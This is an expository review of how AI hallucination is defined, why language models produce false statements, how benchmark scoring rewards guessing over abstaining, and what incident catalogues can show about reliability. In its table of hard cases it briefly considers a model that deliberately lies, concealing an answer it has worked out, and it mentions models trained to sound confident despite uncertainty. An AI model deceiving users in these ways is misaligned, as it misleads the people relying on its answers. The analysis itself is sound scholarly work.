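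The misrepresentation must also be unintended. Scientists often simplify on purpose, for instance by leaving friction out of a calculation, and they allow for this when they use the result. A hallucination is an accidental product of the generating process, so nobody has allowed for it in advance.

Finally, the error must come from how the model generates its output, not from its training data or the inputs it receives in use. If someone mislabels an item in the training data and the model reproduces the label, the output is an error but not a hallucination. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting molecular structures, may give a compact shape to a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. This error meets all three conditions because chemists read the structure as a picture of the molecule, nobody put the false shape there on purpose, and the model didn't copy it from a faulty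 record.

Training shapes everything a model does, as Rathkopf acknowledges, so the last condition can only mean that the model didn't copy this particular error from its training data. That is hard to establish for a chatbot. To show that a false claim about a minor politician was new, a researcher would have to search the training data for it, and developers rarely publish those data in full.

Rathkopf measures error against the world, and argues against measuring it against the training data. The main target is a 2025 study by Aithal and colleagues of small diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps. Aithal and colleagues class an output $x$ as a hallucination if real data of that kind are sufficiently rare, that is, if

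$$q(x) \le \varepsilon$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability density of the real data at $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. They also tested a filter that discards suspicious outputs, and reported that it removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept the vast majority of the rest.

Rathkopf accepts this approach for artificial datasets, where the researchers know how the data arose. But scientists use generative models to find structure that the data don't show explicitly, so an output unlike the known examples could be a mistake or a discovery. Filtering out everything unusual would remove both. Rathkopf adds that a dataset reflects the instruments and experimental designs used to produce it. Scientists collect data to learn about proteins or the weather, so a model that matched the data but got the protein wrong would not serve their purpose.

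The same reasoning applies to language models. If a hallucination is defined as a departure from the training text, the new counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture could count as one, along with an invented court case. Someone who prefers the groundedness definition could reply that the counterexample follows from ordinary algebra, which the training text contains. But a mathematician has to check the algebra to decide whether it follows, which amounts to checking whether the claim is true.

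In practice, someone must know the truth about the target to apply Rathkopf's standard. This is easy for the height of a mountain, but a question at the edge of research may have no known answer to compare with.

### Eight hard cases

The table applies four definitions to eight cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences, since the sources for the definitions discuss only a few of these cases, and Rathkopf wrote the three conditions with scientific uses of AI in mind. The "plausible falsehood" column also gives the verdict on factuality. The "unfaithful" column assumes that the chatbot was working from a document and, unless the case implies otherwise, that the document doesn't mention the matter.

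| Case | Plausible falsehood | Not grounded in training data or prompt | Unfaithful to a supplied text | Meets Rathkopf's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess: the right birthday, with no record of it in the training data | No | Yes | Yes, extrinsic | No |
| Misconception copied from the web pages in the training data | Yes | No | Yes, extrinsic | No |
| Outdated answer: the name of last year's champion, who has since lost the title | Yes | No | Yes, extrinsic | Probably not |
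| True claim with an invented citation | Yes, the citation | Yes, the citation | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, the citation |
| Summary without a needed caveat: a drug "lowered blood pressure", but the article adds that the trial included only men | No | No | No, strictly | Arguably |
| Miscounted letter: two Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Yes | Yes | Yes, intrinsic | Yes |
| Deliberate lie: the model's working contains the right answer and a plan to conceal it | Yes | Yes | Yes, extrinsic | Unclear |
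| Fiction on request | No | Yes, taken literally | Yes, taken literally | No |

A lucky guess is true but ungrounded, while a copied misconception is grounded but false. Someone who has to act on a single answer should worry more about the misconception, because the lucky guess is right. But even a correct guess is a bad sign about the chatbot as a source, because a chatbot that guesses birthdays at random will be right only about once in 365 attempts.

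The training data about the champion were accurate when people wrote them. The error comes from the age of the data, so it probably doesn't meet Rathkopf's requirement that the model itself produce the error. One could object that no page in the training data claimed the champion would still hold the title a year later, and that the model added this claim by answering in the present tense.

The invented citation is a hallucination under every definition, but researchers will count it only if they check citations. A grader who checks only whether the main claim is true will mark the answer correct. Liu and colleagues let each study's designers decide which claims to extract from an answer, and ask them to state their choice.

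The summary of the drug trial is harder to cover with a definition of hallucination. Each remaining sentence is true and appears in the article, but a reader would still get the wrong idea of what the trial showed. Rathkopf's first condition can cover it, because the condition depends on how people usually read such outputs, and readers of a medical summary may assume that it would mention such an important limit. The same argument would apply to the agent's sales report that doesn't mention the missing spreadsheet.

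A lie is a plausible falsehood whatever its origin. It is less clear whether a lie meets Rathkopf's conditions. It seems to fail the second, because a lie is hardly an unintended artefact. But Rathkopf is contrasting such artefacts with simplifications that scientists introduce and allow for, and the user has made no such allowance for a lie. Liu and colleagues' account is also unclear about lies. Their formula counts any false claim, including a lie, but they write that they want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors in the model's picture of the world. They set aside cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. A user who sees only the answer can't tell those cases from errors in the model's picture of the world.

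The groundedness definition needs an exception for fiction, since a new short story is full of people and events that appear in no source. Kalai and colleagues exempt falsehoods when a user has asked for fiction. Rathkopf's account doesn't need an exception, because people don't normally read a story as a report of real events. Neither approach settles how to treat an ambiguous request, such as the one for an essay on the blue wolf.

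### The dispute over the word

In psychology and medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, such as a voice that nobody else hears. A chatbot that invents a court case has not misperceived anything, so some writers prefer "confabulation", which means filling a gap in memory with a false account without intending to deceive. Vannacci (2026) makes this argument in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal NEJM AI, and proposes separating ordinary from delusional confabulation in clinical settings. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an exchange about the same term between two correspondents, Thornton and Brender. Thornton gave invented references as an example of confabulation. Brender agreed that using "hallucination" for AI is stigmatising and wrote that it "should be abandoned".

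LIMSWiki lists "fabrication" among the alternatives in the literature. The word avoids psychiatric language and suits invented references well, but it is an odd description of miscounting letters and could suggest an intention to deceive. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* uses a blunter word in its title.

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all the metaphors that draw on the human mind. They start from the theory that a metaphor helps people understand one thing (the target) through another they understand better (the source). A metaphor can fail because the two are too different, because their parts can't be matched in a workable way, or because the source is itself unclear. Their example of an unclear source is "life is hell", since most people know more about life than about hell.

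In their view, "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are and what causes them. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucinations also belong to perception, whereas producing language is a kind of action.

Pantsar and Fabry consider "confabulation" little better, because psychologists use it for several different things. They consider narrowing it to false memories of one's own past, but a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. They also argue that people confabulate partly to make sense of events that matter to them, and see no evidence that chatbots do this. The abstract of the later version in the philosophy journal Synthese no longer names confabulation among the most popular metaphors.

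They recommend plain words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong", and they answer the objection that this is only a quarrel over words. Few people think a thermostat literally wants the room to be warmer, but a chatbot's fluent replies could lead users to take talk of its mind literally and to trust it with emotional problems it can't understand. They also suspect that companies like the word "hallucination" because it makes a product's weakness sound less like a mistake.

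Their case against the metaphor as an explanation is strong, but they may go too far in claiming that no workable match exists. A citation to a work that doesn't exist does resemble a perception of something that isn't there. Rathkopf also calls the comparison with human perception misleading, but he finds one useful likeness to a visual illusion. A false output is still a hallucination after someone has recognised it as false, just as two lines of equal length can still look unequal after someone has measured them.

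A plain word like "wrong" has a drawback too, because it covers both copied misconceptions and invented citations. Researchers who want to separate them would need another term.

Others keep the word because they see no prospect of removing it. Rathkopf calls it entrenched and suspects that insisting on a replacement "would be futile", and Liu and colleagues call a ban unrealistic. The Cambridge dictionary added the AI sense in 2023. This reply doesn't answer Pantsar and Fabry, since a popular word can still mislead, but it does suggest that a clear definition will achieve more than a campaign for a new name.

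### Which errors a study counts, and what would cure them

How a study defines hallucination can change its result. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. Eighty-five answers are true and well supported, two are lucky guesses, five are copied misconceptions, three are out of date, and five are inventions. A study that counts plausible falsehoods would report 13 hallucinations. One that counts ungrounded answers would report seven, and one that follows Rathkopf would report five. If the developer then added a web search that corrected the three outdated answers and changed nothing else, the first study would find 23% fewer hallucinations, and the other two would find no improvement.

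Users would still be better off with the search, so a low hallucination rate under a narrow definition doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. Premise 2 concerns how often chatbots fail in ways that matter, so the count should include the copied and outdated answers. A narrow definition is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what to repair.

Better data would help with the copied misconception, because the model reproduced what it learned. Search would help with the outdated champion if it finds a recent page. Liu and colleagues explain that search widens the model's view of the reference world, so it works best when the answer is a fact in some document. It does much less for an agent that must track the state of a program, and a model may misread even the right page. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about counting letters. The whole word is already in the prompt, so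 there is nothing to look up, but a better model, DeepSeek-R1, did help.

For some questions, none of these fixes would work. If a person has never made their birthday public, no collection of text will contain it, and the chatbot can avoid a false answer only by abstaining. Abstaining is less useful when the answer is available and the model has missed it. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that does not notice a "Submit" button on a web page. If it reports that it is unsure how to continue, it avoids a false statement, but the user still has to submit the form.

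## Why language models produce false statements, and whether they must

DeepSeek-V3 could have avoided all three wrong birthdays by saying it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it guessed because pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions, and most of the tests that developers then use give no credit for admitting a gap. Other researchers have gone further and published proofs that language models will always hallucinate. If those proofs applied to chatbots as people use them, waiting for a model that never hallucinates would be pointless.

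### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a text with an easier task, deciding whether a finished text is valid. A model that writes only valid text has in effect made that decision about everything it might have written. So if the decision is hard, writing only valid text must be hard too.

They formalise this with a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, and assume that the training data contain no errors. This assumption favours the model, since real training data do contain errors. Under these conditions, a program that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that recites a random training document. But neither program achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the language as a whole. A model that matched them exactly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount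 of data.

The judging test consists half of valid texts, drawn with the frequencies of the training distribution, and half of errors picked at random. The language model serves as the judge. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability greater than one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

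Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of test texts that it misjudges. $|V|$ is the number of valid texts and $|E|$ the number of possible errors, so the fraction is small when possible errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. Calibration here concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence a chatbot states to the user.

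Suppose, for example, that the only texts are statements of the birthdays of 1,000 people, with one true date and 364 false ones for each person, and that the training data cover 500 of them. A calibrated model puts half its probability on the 500 birthdays it has seen and spreads the other half evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 500 people. When used to classify statements as true or false, it accepts the birthdays it has seen and rejects every statement about the other 500 people, including the true ones. Those true statements are half of the valid texts and therefore a quarter of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.25. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is 2 × 0.25 − 1/364, or about 49.7%. The model generates a false birthday 49.9% of the time.

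The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model must generate that error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model must then have put the missing probability on other texts that the judge rejects, and nearly all of those are false.

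Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted texts by a single factor and rescaling the rest would lower the average penalty on the training text, so an easy improvement would still be available. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

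Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to the goal of matching a distribution from limited data. The errors don't depend on the model producing one word at a time, which, they point out, is also how people speak.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound gives a high error rate only where true statements are hard to tell from false ones, which is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a woman called Alexa Wilkins who had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if a model makes up sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, because no rule connects people with their lunches. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind an inequality such as 572 < 120523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

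Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many patternless facts are missing from the training data. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates the chance that the next fact will be one that doesn't appear there at all. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

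The word "about" covers several corrections. With 99% probability, the theorem guarantees

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The third term matters more. It takes off about 12 points if there are a million examples, but only 1.5 points if there are 100 million. A singleton rate of 20% therefore guarantees an error rate of about 8% in the smaller case and 18% in the larger, before any allowance for miscalibration. The theorem also describes a calibrated model that does hardly worse than the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

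The theorem also assumes that people ask about things in the same proportions as the training data mention them. Someone who asks only about Einstein's birthday will get correct answers, while someone who asks about private individuals will get wrong answers more often than average.

Developers can't solve the problem just by including plenty of "I don't know" in the training data. Kalai and Vempala left abstention out of their model, but the 2025 theorem includes it, and the bound still holds. A base model learns to abstain as often as the writers of its training data did, but those writers were reporting gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the model's.

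For facts that nearly always appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala put references to books and articles in this group, because even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the invented citations that Yin found in scientific papers, which are among the best-documented hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles, and they recommend letting it consult a database, even one built entirely from its own training data.

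The theory has some experimental support. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of the paper, cites a study by Miao and Kearns in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Kalai and colleagues say the study largely corroborates the predicted relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

A weakness of the earlier theorem is its definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala count a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could have produced it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This matters little for statements about people's lunches and birthdays, since a new one is almost certain to be false, but it matters more for mathematics or science, where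 a capable model might work out something new.

### Causes other than rare facts

Some errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task, however much data it has. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and likewise "his mind", so if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that can use earlier words doesn't have this problem. Letter counting is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 got it wrong because it works on tokens, but DeepSeek-R1 got it right.

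Other questions are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time. If someone encrypts a message with a sound method and asks a chatbot what it means, no amount of training will reveal the answer. But "I don't know" is a valid response here, so the difficulty of the question doesn't explain why a chatbot would give a false answer.

A question may also be unlike anything in the training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which some models get wrong. A model trained on many comparisons of light and heavy materials, but few examples of the trick version, could easily answer "lead".

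Finally, training data contain errors, and base models repeat them. Post-training has reduced some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Abstaining when uncertain helps less with them than with obscure facts such as birthdays, because repetition in the training data can make a model confident in a falsehood.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers measure progress gives them a reason not to push this very far. Most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero.

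"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, replies that don't meaningfully help the user get a 3 or 4, and fair replies with problems such as hallucinations get a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

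Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, so a technique that removes many false answers can appear to make a model worse if it also removes a few lucky guesses. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with chatbots' overuse of the word "Certainly" at the start of an answer. A developer can add one test for that habit and train it away without lowering the model's other scores. Adding one test for hallucination doesn't work as well, because improving on it lowers the scores on nearly all the others. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since guessing still improves the score on average whenever the search finds nothing.

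OpenAI's SimpleQA results are an example. In a new run for the 2026 version of the paper, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with only 20.8% for GPT-5-mini.

The same figures also limit the argument, because they show that benchmark scoring gives developers a reason to train models that guess but doesn't force them to. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so a developer can evidently accept a lower score in return for fewer errors. By December 2025, the company's published guidelines for its models ranked a wrong answer below no answer.

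### Scoring that penalises errors

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0, while an error would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

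$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring the same guess is worth 0.6 points.

The first version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, and the 2026 version uses 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that was 70% sure would gain an average of 0.1 points by answering, even though its instructions were to abstain.

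Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself. Otherwise, developers would keep arguing over the right penalty, since a false answer does more harm in some uses than in others. With the penalty stated, a single model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

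To test the proposal, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four models in February 2026. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and gives the first if they agree or abstains if they don't. The table shows average scores when the questions included no information about scoring.

| Model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, with comparison | Errors cost 1 point, single answer | Errors cost 1 point, with comparison |
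|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Comparing answers lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score under grading that deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that prevented many false answers.

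When the questions included the scoring rule, the method helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers changed the method for that case and had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. More strikingly, when the models gave single answers and the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question, even though the instructions included the penalty.

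The experiment shows which methods a new scoring rule would favour, but not that models trained under such a rule would hallucinate less in ordinary use. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that people in ordinary use rarely say how confident an answer has to be. A model might learn to abstain when a penalty is stated and keep guessing otherwise.

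Some evaluations have moved in the proposed direction. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, though accuracy remains its main measure. Kalai and colleagues don't accept calibration error as a substitute for penalties, because a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have a perfect calibration score.

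### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper claims only that "calibrated" models must hallucinate, and they warn readers against concluding that hallucination can't be avoided. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do make that stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, without assuming calibration. They treat a language model as a computable function from text to text, meaning one that a computer program can carry out. They also assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, and that some computable function gives it. They define a model as hallucinating if, however long it is trained, its output still differs from the correct answer on some question.

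The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It uses a table with a column for every possible question and a row for every model in a list that a program could generate, with each stage of a model's training as a separate row. All existing models fit into such a list. The correct answer to the first question is defined as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once.

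A single error might not matter much, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the result. They define the correct answer to each question as one that differs from the answers of all models listed up to that point. The fifth model is then wrong about the fifth question and every later one, so each model is wrong infinitely often. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of it.

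That last step is the weakest. The proof shows that for any list of models, there is some set of correct answers that none of them fully matches, but the researchers construct those answers by contradicting the models. In the strengthened version, each model gets everything wrong after a certain point in the list of questions. Questions about the capitals of countries are different, because their correct answers don't depend on what any model outputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The proof shows this for the answers it constructs, but gives no error rate for the questions people ask.

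Xu and colleagues also name real tasks that no existing model can always do, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. There are about a thousand strings of length 10 and more than a billion of length 30, so the list soon takes more time than any current model can spend on an answer. People and ordinary software face the same limit, and a chatbot can respond by saying that the list is too long.

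The paper acknowledges that its conclusion covers only models that eventually answer some question outside their training data, since a model that never answers never hallucinates. It also acknowledges that its theorem for all computable models doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the correct answers from somewhere other than its training examples, such as a search engine or a database. The paper calls such aids potentially effective but leaves open how well they would work on a large scale.

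*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) argues that a model cannot escape hallucination by abstaining. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating. Any sentence the model produced would contradict the request, and the paper counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. A refusal is a failure, but it doesn't give the user a false belief, so an argument about whether people can trust a chatbot's statements has to distinguish failing a task from stating something false.

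### The trade-off between breadth and consistency

A separate line of research concerns whether a model can avoid errors and still produce the full range of valid text. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan began it with a guessing game. One player secretly chooses a set from a known collection and reveals its members one at a time, and an algorithm must name new members. Suppose the possible sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the first numbers revealed are 12, 24 and 60. The algorithm can safely offer any other multiple of 12, because every set that contains 12 contains those too. But if it offers only those and the secret set is the multiples of 6, it will miss numbers such as 18 and 30. If it offers 18 and the secret set is the multiples of 12, it makes an error.

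In this example, the algorithm will eventually be given the smallest member, which identifies the set. For richer collections, the uncertainty may never go away. Kleinberg and Mullainathan found an algorithm that eventually makes no errors, but it gives up part of the range of valid text, a failure known as mode collapse. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied whether an algorithm can avoid errors and still cover the full range. Kalai and colleagues summarise this research as showing that, for many collections, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss some valid text.

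Recent papers treat hallucination as something to limit. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that an algorithm often cannot avoid all errors if it has to cover the set quickly enough, but that allowing sparse errors makes broad coverage possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that how much error is required depends on the collection. For every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection allows exactly that combination and nothing better.

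These results apply more to open-ended writing than to answering questions. A chatbot asked for the capital of France needs one correct sentence, no matter how many other true sentences about France it could have produced. Breadth matters more when a user asks for twenty little-known novels about lighthouses, because a chatbot that listed only books it had good evidence for might stop at six.

### What abstention does to the argument

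Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that they are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything outside its range. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates.

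Their bound allows for this, because such a system is badly calibrated in the sense the bound uses. In the example of the 1,000 birthdays, a model could give the 500 dates it has seen and put the rest of its probability on "I don't know". All of its probability would then be on texts that it accepts, but those texts make up only half of the training distribution, so $\delta$ is 0.5 and the minimum error rate guaranteed by the bound falls from nearly 50% to zero. The model makes no false statements, but it no longer imitates the training text, which contains birthdays it can't supply. Its stated confidence can still be well calibrated.

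The reply refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but the calculator and database are a poor substitute for a chatbot. People use chatbots because chatbots will attempt questions that nobody prepared them for. A model that does this has to work out which answers it can support, and the negative scores on SimpleQA show that four leading models were bad at this in early 2026. Even a model that did it well would still repeat misconceptions copied from its training data.

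*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the more moderate position in its title. That position is compatible with Xu and colleagues' theorem, which proves that errors exist but not how often they occur, and with Kalai and Vempala's, which gives a rate only for calibrated models and facts without a pattern. A company's product may differ from a base model in its post-training, access to search and readiness to abstain, and each of these can move the error rate well away from the singleton rate.

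Hallucination is inevitable in the sense that no chatbot can answer every question and always be right. That doesn't determine how often a particular product makes false statements. The computability proof applies to both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini gave nearly four times as many false answers on SimpleQA.

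## What a list of failures can show about reliability

Someone could collect 100 of o4-mini's false answers on SimpleQA and 100 of GPT-5-mini's without learning that one model had erred far more often than the other. Supporting Premise 2 requires an error rate, which depends on the number of correct answers as well as wrong ones, and on which questions people asked.

### Reliability and the range of questions

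In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. In one example, Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. His belief couldn't have been wrong, because a mathematical truth can't turn out false, but it still isn't justified.

Goldman's theory, process reliabilism, counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Sight, memory and good reasoning usually do, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory leaves the required share of true beliefs vague. It can be less than 100% but must be well above 50%. For someone who believes whatever a chatbot answers, the share is

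$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true answers}}{\text{all answers}}$$

over some range of questions. The difficulty lies in choosing the range.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near the house. The way she formed it can be described as seeing, as recognising a leaf by its shape, or as naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass. Sight is fairly reliable, and recognising maple leaves by their shape is probably more so, but naming trees behind solid obstructions is generally very unreliable. Since each description has its own reliability, we can't use reliabilism to judge whether Smith's belief is justified until we decide which description counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

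A chatbot's error rate depends on which answers are counted. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a baby. The reply could be counted among all chatbot answers, this model's answers with search on, or this model's answers about drug doses. Suppose also that people ask this chatbot 1,000 questions about doses, and it gets 1% of the 900 about adults wrong and 30% of the 100 about babies wrong. That makes 9 + 30 = 39 errors, or 3.9% of all its dose answers. The company could truthfully advertise that 96% of its dose answers are right, but the error rate for questions about babies, like the parent's, is nearly eight times the average.

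Choosing narrower ranges doesn't solve the problem, because the narrowest range contains only the answer itself, and its reliability is 100% if the answer is true and 0% if it is false. Conee and Feldman looked for a principled choice in common sense, science and context, and called the prospects "worse than bleak". Others are more hopeful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people largely agreed on how someone else had reached a belief. It also reports Goldman's reply about Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. A friend who watches her can tell that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to describe it in detail.

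In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) applies the problem to AI. Most people would describe the belief-forming process as believing the AI's output. That description covers every input the system could receive, and nearly every AI system is unreliable over that range. One image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Buijsman thinks people can still get justified beliefs from such systems, so he proposes measuring reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this range must still be wide enough to rule out answers that are correct only by accident.

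Reliability also changes over time. Weather forecasts have improved since 2006, so a person who believes the forecast today is using a more reliable process than someone who did so then. Similarly, the name "ChatGPT" has referred to many different models since 2022.

"Chatbots are unreliable" and "this model is reliable with search on" can therefore both be true. A range of questions is useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer if they can tell in advance that their question falls within it. For example, a parent can recognise a question about a baby's dose without knowing whether the model will get it wrong.

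### Why a catalogue cannot give an error rate

A chatbot that answers a million questions a day and is wrong once in 10,000 gives 100 wrong answers a day, enough to fill a catalogue of 100 entries. A chatbot that answers as many questions but is wrong once in five gives 200,000 wrong answers a day, enough to fill a catalogue of that length in under a minute. A reader who saw only the two catalogues couldn't tell that one chatbot is wrong 2,000 times as often as the other.

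Knowing how fast a catalogue grows would help only if the reader also knew how many questions people had asked and how many errors had gone unreported. The expected number of entries is

$$C = N \times e \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $e$ is the error rate and $r$ is the share of errors that reach the catalogue. With a million answers, an error rate of 1% and a reporting share of 1% give 100 entries, but so do an error rate of 10% and a reporting share of 0.1%. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the same point about harm from AI in general. Raw counts of incidents mix the scale of use, the harm per use and people's tendency to report it.

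A single entry may also represent many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented one case each, but that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total, because some described large groups of users. They treat such totals as a lower limit on the actual harm.

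The share of errors that people report also varies with the type of error and the company. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that collections of incidents favour sudden and alarming events over slow harms such as growing dependency. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. That study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Google's parent, Alphabet. OpenAI also has a very large number of users, so its total doesn't show that its products fail more often per answer.

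A list of failures can make a chatbot look less reliable than it is, because collectors leave out correct answers, or more reliable, because they miss errors that nobody noticed. Readers can't tell from the list alone which effect is larger.

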